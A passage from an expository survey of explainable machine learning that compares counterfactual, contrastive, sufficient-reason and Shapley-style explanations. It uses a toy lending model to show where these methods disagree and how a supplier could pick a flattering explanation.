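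The obvious remedy is to give B both answers. Wachter and colleagues propose starting the search from several random inputs, which can lead to different answers, and presenting the results as a diverse set. But two random starts may end at almost the same point, so diversity isn't guaranteed. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) add in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* that most methods have to solve the problem again for each new answer, and that each answer is still fragile. The nearest counterfactual is right at the model's decision boundary, so an applicant who falls slightly short of it is refused again.

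Their alternative is an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature, chosen so that every combination of values within the ranges gets the wanted output. Formally, they look for the x that minimises

d(x, x̂)  subject to  h(x + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

where x̂ is the real input, h is the model's score, τ is the score needed for approval, and ρ is the half-width of the ranges. That is an infinite number of conditions, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

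1. Find the nearest input that the model approves.
2. Search the box of ranges around it for the input with the lowest score.
3. If the model refuses that input, record how far it is from the centre of the box and in which direction. Then find the nearest centre that the model approves even after every recorded shift.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the box contains no refusals.

Suppose a model approves loans for applicants with salaries of at least $50,000, and we set ρ to $2,100. The first step finds $50,000. The lowest salary in the box around it is $47,900, which the model refuses, so the centre moves up to $52,100. The box now runs from $50,000 to $54,200, and the model approves every salary in it. This matches Maragno and colleagues' example, in which an applicant would get the loan with any salary in that range.

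The applicant could easily misread it, though, because the upper limit in this model comes from our choice of ρ, and a salary of $60,000 would also get the loan. "At least $50,000" would be shorter and more informative. Ranges are more useful when several features interact or when too high a value can also lead to a refusal.

The guarantee also has drawbacks. A wider box has its centre farther from the applicant's real situation. The method varies only numerical features, so it doesn't help with B's choice between an income and a guarantor. The guarantee also covers only the current model. For any width of box and any size of change to the model, however small, Maragno and colleagues can construct an applicant for whom the centre of the box no longer works after the change. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) has since compared ranges with single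 points in a user study.

### The foil

So far, the lender's model could only approve or refuse an application, so "why not?" has meant "why not approve?". Many models have more than two possible outcomes. If a lender can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a member of staff, "Why did you refuse me?" could mean "rather than approve me" or "rather than let a person look at it". The alternative the asker has in mind is called the foil, and a contrastive explanation compares the actual outcome with a foil.

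Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces the idea through philosophy. In a well-known example from Garfinkel, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that this was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

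The philosophers David Lewis and Peter Lipton gave slightly different rules for a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?". Lewis asked for an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q happened. For example, he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University had invited him, and that invitation would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. Lipton's difference condition (1990) requires a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the actual history of not-Q. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. It would fail Lipton's condition because the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, would have occurred.

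Miller applies the difference condition to an image classifier that correctly labels a picture as a crow. If someone asks why it is a crow, the features behind the label include the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If someone asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie, most of that list is useless, because the person already knows the picture shows a bird, and magpies have beaks and feathers too. In Miller's example, a good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. The foil makes the answer shorter and shows what the asker doesn't know.

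Some philosophers do not accept that contrastive questions are special. Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", which an ordinary explanation can answer. Lipton replied that this would require a full explanation of P and another of not-Q, which is more than the asker wants. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that Ruben also doubts that contrastive theories are necessary. For explaining a model, the dispute matters less than whether naming a foil changes which features the answer should mention, and one can check that with arithmetic.

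Miller distinguishes a foil, which is a different output for the same input, from a surrogate, which is an outcome that really happened in another case. In "Why did the model refuse me but approve my neighbour?", the neighbour's approval is the surrogate. A Shapley calculation with a single person as the baseline answers this kind of question, as in the earlier comparisons of A with approved applicants. The other case can also be the same person at a different time, as when a model approves someone one year and refuses them the next.

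### Attributing the gap between two scores

Suppose a lender's model scores each possible output and chooses the one with the highest score. For one applicant, missed payments add 2.0 to the score for "refuse" and 1.8 to the score for "refer to a person". A short time in the current job adds 1.0 to the score for "refuse" and 0 to the score for "refer to a person". Nothing else about the applicant affects the two scores.

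| | Missed payments | Short job tenure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "refuse" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Score for "refer to a person" | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Without a foil, missed payments are the main reason for the refusal, since they account for 2.0 of the 3.0 points. They hardly explain why the model refused the applicant rather than referring them, because they support a referral almost as strongly. Job tenure accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 points between those two outputs. For an applicant who had hoped for approval, the foil is "approve". If missed payments lower the score for "approve" by 1.5 and job tenure doesn't affect it, missed payments account for 3.5 points of the difference and job tenure for 1.0, so missed payments are again the main reason.

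This is contrastive attribution, and many existing methods can already compute it. The Shapley value of a difference between two scores equals the difference between their Shapley values, so anyone with an attribution for each output can subtract one from the other. Subtracting works better than placing the two attributions side by side. Rathi answers "Why P, not Q?" by listing the features with positive values for P and those with negative values for Q. For the applicant in the table, this would list missed payments and job tenure, in that order, as reasons for "refuse", and nothing as a reason against "refer". Miller argues more generally that two complete explanations are longer and less relevant than the difference between them.

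*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied contrastive attribution to language models, which choose each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already applied the idea to text classifiers, which have far fewer outputs. In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the most weight to "from", which only explains why the next word ends in "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the word "dog" favours "barking", and when the foil is "walking", the word "stop" does.

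They adapted three attribution methods, of which erasure is the easiest to follow. To score an input word, delete it and see how far the output for the target falls. Then subtract the fall in the output for the foil:

[q(target | x) − q(target | x without the word)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without the word)]

A word scores highly if deleting it makes the target less likely and the foil more likely. The other two methods use the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, which takes less compute because the model doesn't have to run again for every deleted word.

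Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences in which one known word determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". The contrastive versions generally identified the decisive word better than the ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the decisive word was farther from the prediction. These results are encouraging, but GPT-2 may not rely on the same words a grammarian would, so the test measures how sensible the explanations are more directly than how faithful they are to the model.

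*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) later found a flaw in the subtraction. It studied models that translate spoken English into languages with grammatical gender, and asked which parts of the audio made a model choose, for example, "curiosa" over "curioso" in the Italian for "I am curious". When the target is far more probable than the foil, the foil's term is too small to matter, so the result is almost the same as an ordinary attribution.

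For example, suppose the target has a probability of 0.9 and the foil 0.001, and silencing part of the audio halves both. That part has no effect on the choice between them, but the difference score is 0.4495, nearly all of it from the target. Conti and colleagues instead measure the drop in the target's share of the two probabilities, p(target) / [p(target) + p(foil)]. Here the share stays the same, so the score is correctly zero.

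For English to French, maps based on the difference score were nearly the same as ordinary, non-contrastive maps (correlation 0.93), while maps based on the new score were much less similar to them (0.33). The researchers then tested both scores by deleting audio, starting with the parts each score ranked most important. With the difference score, deleting 2% of the audio left the model producing either form of the word in fewer than 20% of cases, so the score had mostly found audio that the model needed to produce the word at all. With the new score, deleting 5% switched more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine and about 30% of masculine forms to feminine, counting only cases where the model still produced either form. The researchers suggest that masculine may be the model's default, in which case no particular sound triggers it, so deleting audio would not remove it.

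The flaw comes from subtracting probabilities. Subtracting their logarithms instead avoids it, because halving both probabilities leaves the difference unchanged. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gets the same advantage by using logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities. When a model fails on a realistic benchmark, the method traces the logit difference between the wrong token and a plausible alternative back through every layer to the input.

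### What must be present and what must be absent

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses "contrastive" in a different sense. Its Contrastive Explanations Method produces explanations with two parts. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough to keep the model's output. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the output, so the output depends on its absence. The terms come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever (the pertinent positives) could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills (the pertinent negatives) points to flu.

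To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

c · f(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The term f is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so it falls as another class's score rises relative to the original's. It stops falling once the other class's score is higher by a set margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct typical inputs. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so this term penalises implausible additions.

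The search for a pertinent positive has the same structure, but δ is a part of the input that the method keeps while removing everything else. The term f rewards δ for retaining the original class. In both searches, the program adjusts the weight c over several rounds.

With images of handwritten digits, the method explains why a neural network classifies a 3 as a 3 by highlighting most of the 3 and a short horizontal line that isn't there. Adding the line would turn the digit into a 5. The autoencoder again makes explanations more plausible but less brief. For one image of a 2, a small part of the tail was enough to keep the label without the autoencoder, but with it the method kept more of the digit, which was easier to recognise.

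Dhurandhar and colleagues also asked experts to judge explanations for 45 company invoices that a model had rated as low, medium or high risk. The experts accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 86.6% of LIME's positive features and 88.2% of those from another attribution method. With so few invoices, these gaps amount to one or two cases. The experts also accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, for which the other methods had no equivalent. This suggests that experts find it sensible to explain a rating by what is missing from an invoice as well as by what is present.

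The method needs a definition of "absent". In the digit images, it means a black background. For the lender, we can treat each "no" as an absence, so applicant A's only feature is a steady income. A's pertinent negative is a clean history. A's pertinent positive is empty, because the model refuses even an application with no features, like applicant B's. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative when the pertinent positive is empty.

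Suppose the lender recorded "missed payments" instead of "clean history". The information would be the same, but A's problem would now be a feature that is present. A search that can only add features would find no pertinent negative for A, because A needs to remove a feature.

Artelt and Hammer show that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual. If x′ = x + δ, the smallest δ that changes the output gives the nearest x′ with a different output. Their version lets δ raise or lower any feature, so it would find A's answer under either coding. The 2018 version is a counterfactual search restricted to additions. Pertinent positives don't reduce to counterfactuals in this way because they preserve the output. Artelt and Hammer compute them by first switching off as many features as possible without changing the output, then moving the remaining features back towards their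 original values.

### How "contrastive" and "counterfactual" differ

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input. A contrastive explanation compares the actual output with a different output, the foil. The words are easy to confuse because both involve something that didn't happen, and some philosophers even call the foil "the counterfactual case". Explanations can have either property, both or neither:

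| | No particular foil | A chosen foil |
|---|---|---|
| Says what pushed the scores | ordinary feature attribution | contrastive attribution |
| Describes a changed input | smallest change that gives any other output | smallest change that gives the foil |

Papers often treat counterfactual and contrastive explanations as the same thing. Mittelstadt and colleagues, for instance, describe the counterfactual method they devised in 2017 as a way to compute contrastive explanations. Merging the two does little harm when a model has only two possible outputs. If applicant A learns that a clean history would have led to an approval, A also learns why the model refused the application rather than approving it.

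The distinction matters when there are more than two outputs. The Contrastive Explanations Method compares the original class with whichever other class is easiest to reach, so the person asking doesn't choose the foil. For one medium-risk invoice, its explanation was that being on a list of forbidden parties would have raised the risk to high. That wouldn't help a supplier understand why the invoice wasn't low-risk. The 2017 objective instead requires someone to specify the wanted output y′, which can be the foil.

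For the applicant with missed payments and a short job tenure, job tenure explains most of the gap between "refuse" and "refer", so it is a good contrastive explanation. But if a longer tenure removed the 1.0 points that the short tenure contributes, the scores would be 2.0 for "refuse" and 1.8 for "refer", and the model would still refuse the applicant. Job tenure alone is therefore not a counterfactual explanation, and an applicant who took it for one might stay in a job for years and still be refused.

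A method can combine the two by searching for the smallest change to the input that produces the chosen foil. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) does this for text. In its example, a model is given a letter and predicts that Ann and her children will travel "by train", and someone wants to know why it didn't predict "on foot". The letter mentions meeting Ann at the train station. If a small edit to that sentence changes the prediction to "on foot", the edit identifies what the choice depended on.

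## Do different explanations of one model agree?

Applicant B's refusal has two sufficient reasons, each of which guarantees it. One is the lack of a clean history, and the other is the lack of both an income and a guarantor. B also has two counterfactuals that would lead to approval, a clean history with an income or a clean history with a guarantor. Anyone who knows the sufficient reasons can work out the counterfactuals, and vice versa. Feature attributions have no such exact relation to the other explanation types, and different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction.

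### An exact link between "why" and "why not"

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the link holds for classifiers in general. If f is the model and v is the input, the definitions are:

- A set of features X is a sufficient reason if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that matches v on all the features in X.
- A set of features Y is a change set if f(x) ≠ f(v) for at least one input x that matches v on all the features outside Y.

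Both sets must also be minimal, so removing any feature makes them lose this property. A sufficient reason explains why the model gave this output, and a change set explains why it didn't give another one. A change set lists the features that a counterfactual alters, but not their new values.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. According to the theorem, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the change sets, and vice versa.

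We can check this for applicant B, whose sufficient reasons are {H} and {I, G}. A set that hits both must contain H and either I or G, so the minimal ones are {H, I} and {H, G}, which are B's change sets. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both change sets are {H} and {I, G}, which are B's sufficient reasons. For applicant A, both lists contain only {H}.

Suppose a sufficient reason shared no feature with some change set. We could then hold the reason fixed and alter the features in the change set to get a different output, which contradicts the reason's guarantee of the original one. So every sufficient reason must share a feature with every change set. Conversely, if a set of features overlaps every change set, holding it fixed rules out every change that would alter the output, so the set guarantees the output.

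A feature can therefore change the output by itself only if it appears in every sufficient reason. B has no such feature, because {H} and {I, G} don't overlap.

Ignatiev and colleagues used the theorem to list every explanation of both kinds for models built from many small decision trees. The number varied greatly between datasets. Cases in one lending dataset averaged about two sufficient reasons and two change sets, while those in a dataset of 1,000 German loan applications averaged 59 and 67, respectively. So someone who has settled on one explanation type may still have dozens of true explanations to choose from. The change sets were usually smaller than the sufficient reasons, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features, which makes them easier to read.

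The theorem covers only the question "why not any other output?". If a lender can approve, refuse or refer an application, the sufficient reasons for a refusal rule out both approval and referral, but an applicant who asks "why not refer me?" is asking only about referral. The same paper adapts its search to one chosen alternative, called the foil, but the hitting-set relation then no longer holds.

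Exact explanations are also hard to compute. A large model has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so exact methods reason about its internal structure. Even some models that look readable are hard to explain exactly. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) prove in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that finding one sufficient reason for an ordered list of if-then rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, although their program handled the lists they tested efficiently. For neural networks, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) report in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that exact methods had handled only networks with a few tens of units.

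They address this by considering only inputs within a set distance of the original. The program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, it uses an existing robustness tool to check whether any nearby input now gets a different output, and if so, it fixes that feature again. The hitting-set relation still holds under this restriction, but the explanations can change. In the paper's example, a model outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three features must be fixed to guarantee the output across all possible inputs. If the values can move by no more than 1 in total, fixing x₁ alone is enough.

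### Where attributions part from both

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. By this definition, A's income and missing guarantor are both irrelevant to the refusal, yet their Shapley values are +0.083 and −0.042. A guarantor can't affect the decision while A has an income.

An irrelevant feature can even rank first. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a decision tree with four yes/no features and an input for which three of them form the only sufficient reason. The fourth feature is irrelevant but has the largest Shapley value.

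For example, a hypothetical fraud filter flags a payment if exactly one of three alarms is on and an override switch is off. When all four are off, turning on any one alarm would get the payment flagged, but turning on the override would change nothing because the payment already isn't flagged. If all 16 combinations of settings are equally common, the Shapley values for flagging this payment are −0.120 for each alarm being off and +0.172 for the override being off. The override has the largest value because the calculation also averages over other payments, including those with exactly one alarm on, where the override decides the outcome.

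*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases of the opposite error, in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes/no functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. These results show that such models exist, but not how often trained models behave this way, which the second paper leaves to future research.

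The obvious reply is that Shapley values measure something different, namely how far learning a fact shifts the expected output, averaged over the orders in which the facts could be learned. Before we know A's income, learning that A has no guarantor makes approval less likely, so a small negative value is correct.

In the lender's model, the logical definition of relevance makes every fact in a refused applicant's favour irrelevant. A "yes" can only help in this model, so any facts that guarantee a refusal for somebody with an income also guarantee it for somebody without one. "Has an income" can therefore never be a necessary part of a sufficient reason for refusal. A's income is irrelevant by this definition, even though it is the reason A is one change away from approval and B is two. A user who wanted the evidence against a prediction would get none from this definition.

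So the reply is a good defense of the mathematics, but it doesn't justify ranking features by Shapley value in a chart titled "what mattered most". People often use the values this way, and this is the use the critics object to.

In practice, the two approaches partly overlap. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to tell real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For 100 images, they collected the pixels in the smallest change sets, about 60 of the 784 pixels on average, and compared them with the same number of top-ranked SHAP pixels. The two lists shared 40% of their pixels, compared with about 8% for random lists.

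### Necessity and sufficiency

Two simple measures help to explain the disagreement. A fact is necessary for an output if changing it alone would change the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same whatever the other facts are. Here they are for both applicants, next to their Shapley values for approval:

| Fact | Shapley value | Refusal rate with this fact fixed | Would changing it alone help? | Change sets that include it |
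|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no clean history | −0.417 | 100% | yes | 1 of 1 |
| A: steady income | +0.083 | 50% | no | 0 of 1 |
| A: no guarantor | −0.042 | 75% | no | 0 of 1 |
| B: no clean history | −0.208 | 100% | no | 2 of 2 |
| B: no income | −0.083 | 75% | no | 1 of 2 |
| B: no guarantor | −0.083 | 75% | no | 1 of 2 |

The repayment history has the largest Shapley value for both applicants, but it is necessary only for A's refusal. The Shapley values alone don't show this difference.

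Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measure necessity and sufficiency in larger models. They test whether a feature is necessary by letting a counterfactual program change only that feature and counting how often it finds a counterfactual. They test whether the feature is sufficient by holding it fixed, letting the program change everything else and measuring how far its success rate falls. They applied these tests to the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, for 200 people in each of three datasets about income or credit.

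The top features scored poorly on necessity and sufficiency. In the German credit data, none had a necessity score above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three together could alter nearly every prediction. In the German credit and income data, holding a top feature fixed barely reduced the program's success at finding counterfactuals, so the feature's sufficiency was close to zero. A third dataset included a loan grade that the lending company had calculated from credit scores and other information. This feature dominated the model, but even its sufficiency was below 20% with one of the two counterfactual programs.

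The comparison with the remaining features is uneven, because in the German data it compares one feature with 17. It's also unsurprising that no single feature's value determines a prediction in a model with 20 inputs. A search can also miss counterfactuals that exist. One of the two programs struggled to find several different counterfactuals, which made some features look more sufficient than they were. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that changing the "most important" feature would change the decision. Higher-ranked features did tend to be more necessary than lower-ranked ones.

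Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into attributions by counting how often each feature changes across a set of them. The last column of the table shows the results for A and B. In the German data, the scores from one program had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME or SHAP, and the correlation was sometimes negative.

The differences were larger in a model with 222 features that predicts whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. LIME gave most importance to the patient's complaints, SHAP to demographic details, and the counterfactual counts to the measurements that nurses take on arrival. LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. LIME would probably reassure someone checking the model for bias, while SHAP would probably worry them. Mothilal and colleagues say that the disagreement isn't a criticism of either method, and they recommend using several. That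 is sensible if the user knows which question each method answers, but otherwise three explanations may be more confusing than one.

The methods sometimes agree. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* counted how often each feature changed in counterfactuals for a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, and the features that changed most often had already ranked highly.

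### What an attribution cannot tell a user

Many people use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. One study of clinical trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), who cite this study in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences can be no better than random guessing.

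The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

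If a model's only feature is income, the Shapley value of income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose two such models each give an applicant on £30,000 a score of 0.6, and the average score in both is 0.4. Income gets +0.2 in both cases. But one model's score could rise with income around £30,000 while the other's falls, as long as the scores for much richer or poorer people keep both averages at 0.4. The applicant can't tell from +0.2 whether earning more would help.

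Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, provided the model is flexible enough. They state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls":

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case chances of being right under each of the two behaviours. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so the two scores add up to 1 in either case. No test based only on the attribution can get a higher total.

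This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on real models. To check, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The theorem also has exceptions. Attributions give the right answer for linear models, and the gradient does for very small changes.

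They suggest querying the model directly instead. If the model has ten features and its output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such cases more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. It takes much more computation than one attribution, but it answers the user's actual question.

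*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) extends the doubt to local explanations in general. It concludes that a user learns nothing tangible from them about a complex model's function without also knowing that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. A checked counterfactual still gives the model's output for one other input, but without such an assumption the user learns nothing from it about the output for a third input.

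### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same signs. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

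The researchers then measured agreement between six attribution methods. Their datasets included one about defendants' risk of reoffending, which has seven features, and the German credit data, which has 20. Agreement was generally lower in the German data, perhaps because more features allow more rankings. Agreement was lowest for a model that sorts news stories by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words held the same position in both rankings.

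On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation was only 0.001 when two gradient methods ranked individual pixels. These were Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input.

In a separate online study, 25 people with experience in industry or academia saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7% of those that involved that method. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and nearly a third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor guide for finding out whether the model has learned something unexpected, because the explanation that reveals a fault may well be the one that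 looks wrong.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements. This was 12 of the 14 people in the online study who said they had encountered the problem at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and the other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but the result fits the interviews.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods approximate the model differently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular attribution methods all fit a simple function to the model near the input, but differ in which altered inputs they use and how they penalise a bad fit. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points to a score for each year in a job, and an applicant has been there for three years. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give 2, the effect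 of one more year. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 6, the total contribution of all three years. Krishna and colleagues found the same split in the reoffending data, where plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad but not with Integrated Gradients. Both numbers are correct, but ranking features by one can easily produce a different order from ranking them by the other.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce disagreement by adding a penalty during training, so that different methods give more similar explanations of the finished model. This may be useful to someone who is about to train a model anyway, but it changes the model instead of choosing an explanation for an existing one.

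Agreement between methods also doesn't show that a feature is associated with the target, the quantity the model predicts. A suppressor variable has no statistical association with the target but helps a model correct another variable. For example, one sensor might record the true signal plus drift, and a second sensor only the drift. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, although the drift is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can all give importance to such variables. These explanations are right that the model uses the drift, but someone who took them as evidence that the drift is related to the signal would be wrong, even if all three methods agreed.

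### Can a system pick the most faithful explanation?

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a system could generate several types of explanation and automatically choose the most faithful one. Choosing is hard even among feature attributions. Han and colleagues prove in a "no free lunch" theorem that an explanation that fits a complex model well in one neighbourhood must fit it badly in another.

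They demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and measured how much the output moved. If a method ranks features well, the output should hardly move. When they set these features to zero, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad were best. An automatic system for choosing a method would therefore tend to pick whichever one resembles its own test. Somebody first has to decide which changes to the input matter, and that depends on what the user wants to know.

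Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the model exactly whenever the model is simple enough for the explanation to copy. For numerical data, this rule favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which return the 2 points per year in the job example. The rule is a useful check, but it gives preference to one question, how much the score changes per year. An applicant who wants to know how much three years in the job contributed to the score needs the total of 6 points.

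Comparing different types of explanation is harder still, because faithfulness means something different for each. A counterfactual is faithful if the model gives the promised output for the changed input, which a single query can check. A sufficient reason is faithful only if the model gives the same output for every input that shares certain features, so one exception refutes it. The faithfulness of a LIME attribution is a matter of degree, measured by how closely a weighted sum of features matches the model's outputs on nearby inputs.

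Ranking these explanations by accuracy can mislead, because they cover different amounts of the model's behaviour. In the lender's model, the counterfactual "with a clean history, you would have been approved" is completely accurate for applicant A, and so is the sufficient reason "no clean history". LIME's weighted sum, with all eight applications weighted equally, accounts for only 73% of the variation in the model's output, because a sum can't reproduce "and" and "or". A system that picked the highest score would never show A the attribution. But the counterfactual scores higher partly because it describes only one other application, while the weighted sum approximates the model's output for all eight.

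A system can still use faithfulness as a minimum standard. It could discard counterfactuals that fail when checked, and attributions that fit the model badly in the neighbourhood the user cares about.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

In the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining black boxes and recommends that important decisions use models people can understand directly. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong about the model for some inputs. If a simple stand-in agrees with a black box 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

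The argument applies to stand-ins that try to imitate a whole model, but not to every explanation, because a statement can be exactly true of a model without reproducing it. A's counterfactual is true even though it doesn't cover what the model does with the other applicants. Sufficient reasons can also be exactly true, as can Shapley values if someone computes them in full and states the baseline.

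The exact explanations are narrow, though, and Rudin also complains that explanations often leave out too much for anyone to understand what the model is doing. Exact sufficient reasons have been infeasible to compute for large neural networks, so people mostly use approximations, and Rudin's original objection does apply to these. The impossibility results also show that even exactly computed attributions may not support the conclusions that users draw from them.

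It is often doubtful that black boxes are more accurate than simple models on tables of data, although this is a common reason for keeping them. As a small example, the logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and the neural network that Krishna and colleagues trained on the reoffending data were both 84% accurate. On the German credit data, logistic regression was 74% accurate and the neural network 70%. A lender with data like this would have little reason to start with a neural network. The case for black boxes is much stronger for images and text, where simple models have to work from individual pixels or words.

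Transparent models can also be explained in more than one way, as the lender's two decision trees were. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give a list of rules in which four conditions make up the rule for one input, but two of them are enough to guarantee the output. Someone who reads the whole rule as the explanation will think that the other two mattered. The advantage of a transparent model is that a reader can check whether an explanation includes irrelevant conditions or leaves something out.

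### Choosing a flattering explanation

When several explanations are available, the supplier can choose the one that suits their interests. Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this is a serious problem when the supplier and the recipient want different things. For example, a lender defending a refusal may have a motive to pick a misleading explanation, while a developer looking for a fault has none. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou likewise warn in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) that companies could exploit the disagreement between methods for their own benefit.

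The lender could truthfully tell B either that the model refuses everybody without a clean repayment history or that it refuses everybody with neither an income nor a guarantor. If newspapers had accused the lender of turning away people without well-off relatives, it would have an obvious reason to give the first explanation, and B would have no way of knowing that there was another.

A rule that fixed the explanation type, the method and the baseline in advance would stop the lender from choosing separately for each applicant. It wouldn't help much if the lender wrote the rule, since the lender could still pick a method that makes its model look better on average. In the hospital example, a company that always used LIME would consistently make demographic details look less important than one that always used SHAP. This is a reason for a regulator, or someone else without a stake in the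 result, to make the choice. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* goes further and expresses doubt that current local methods could be appropriate at all under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

Outsiders who can query the model can check a counterfactual with one query and refute a false sufficient reason by finding one exception. To check a Shapley value, they also need to know the baseline and the data behind it. But these checks catch only false explanations. An auditor would have to search independently for other explanations to find out whether the lender has left out a true one that reveals more.

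## What do different users want to know about a model?

One could start from the questions people ask about a model and find the type of explanation that answers each one, instead of letting a lender pick the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues assumed in 2016 that these questions vary from user to user. Researchers had already measured in 2009 what people learn from the answers to different questions. Most later studies have instead asked people which explanations they want, which is easier to find out but less informative.

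### Collecting the questions

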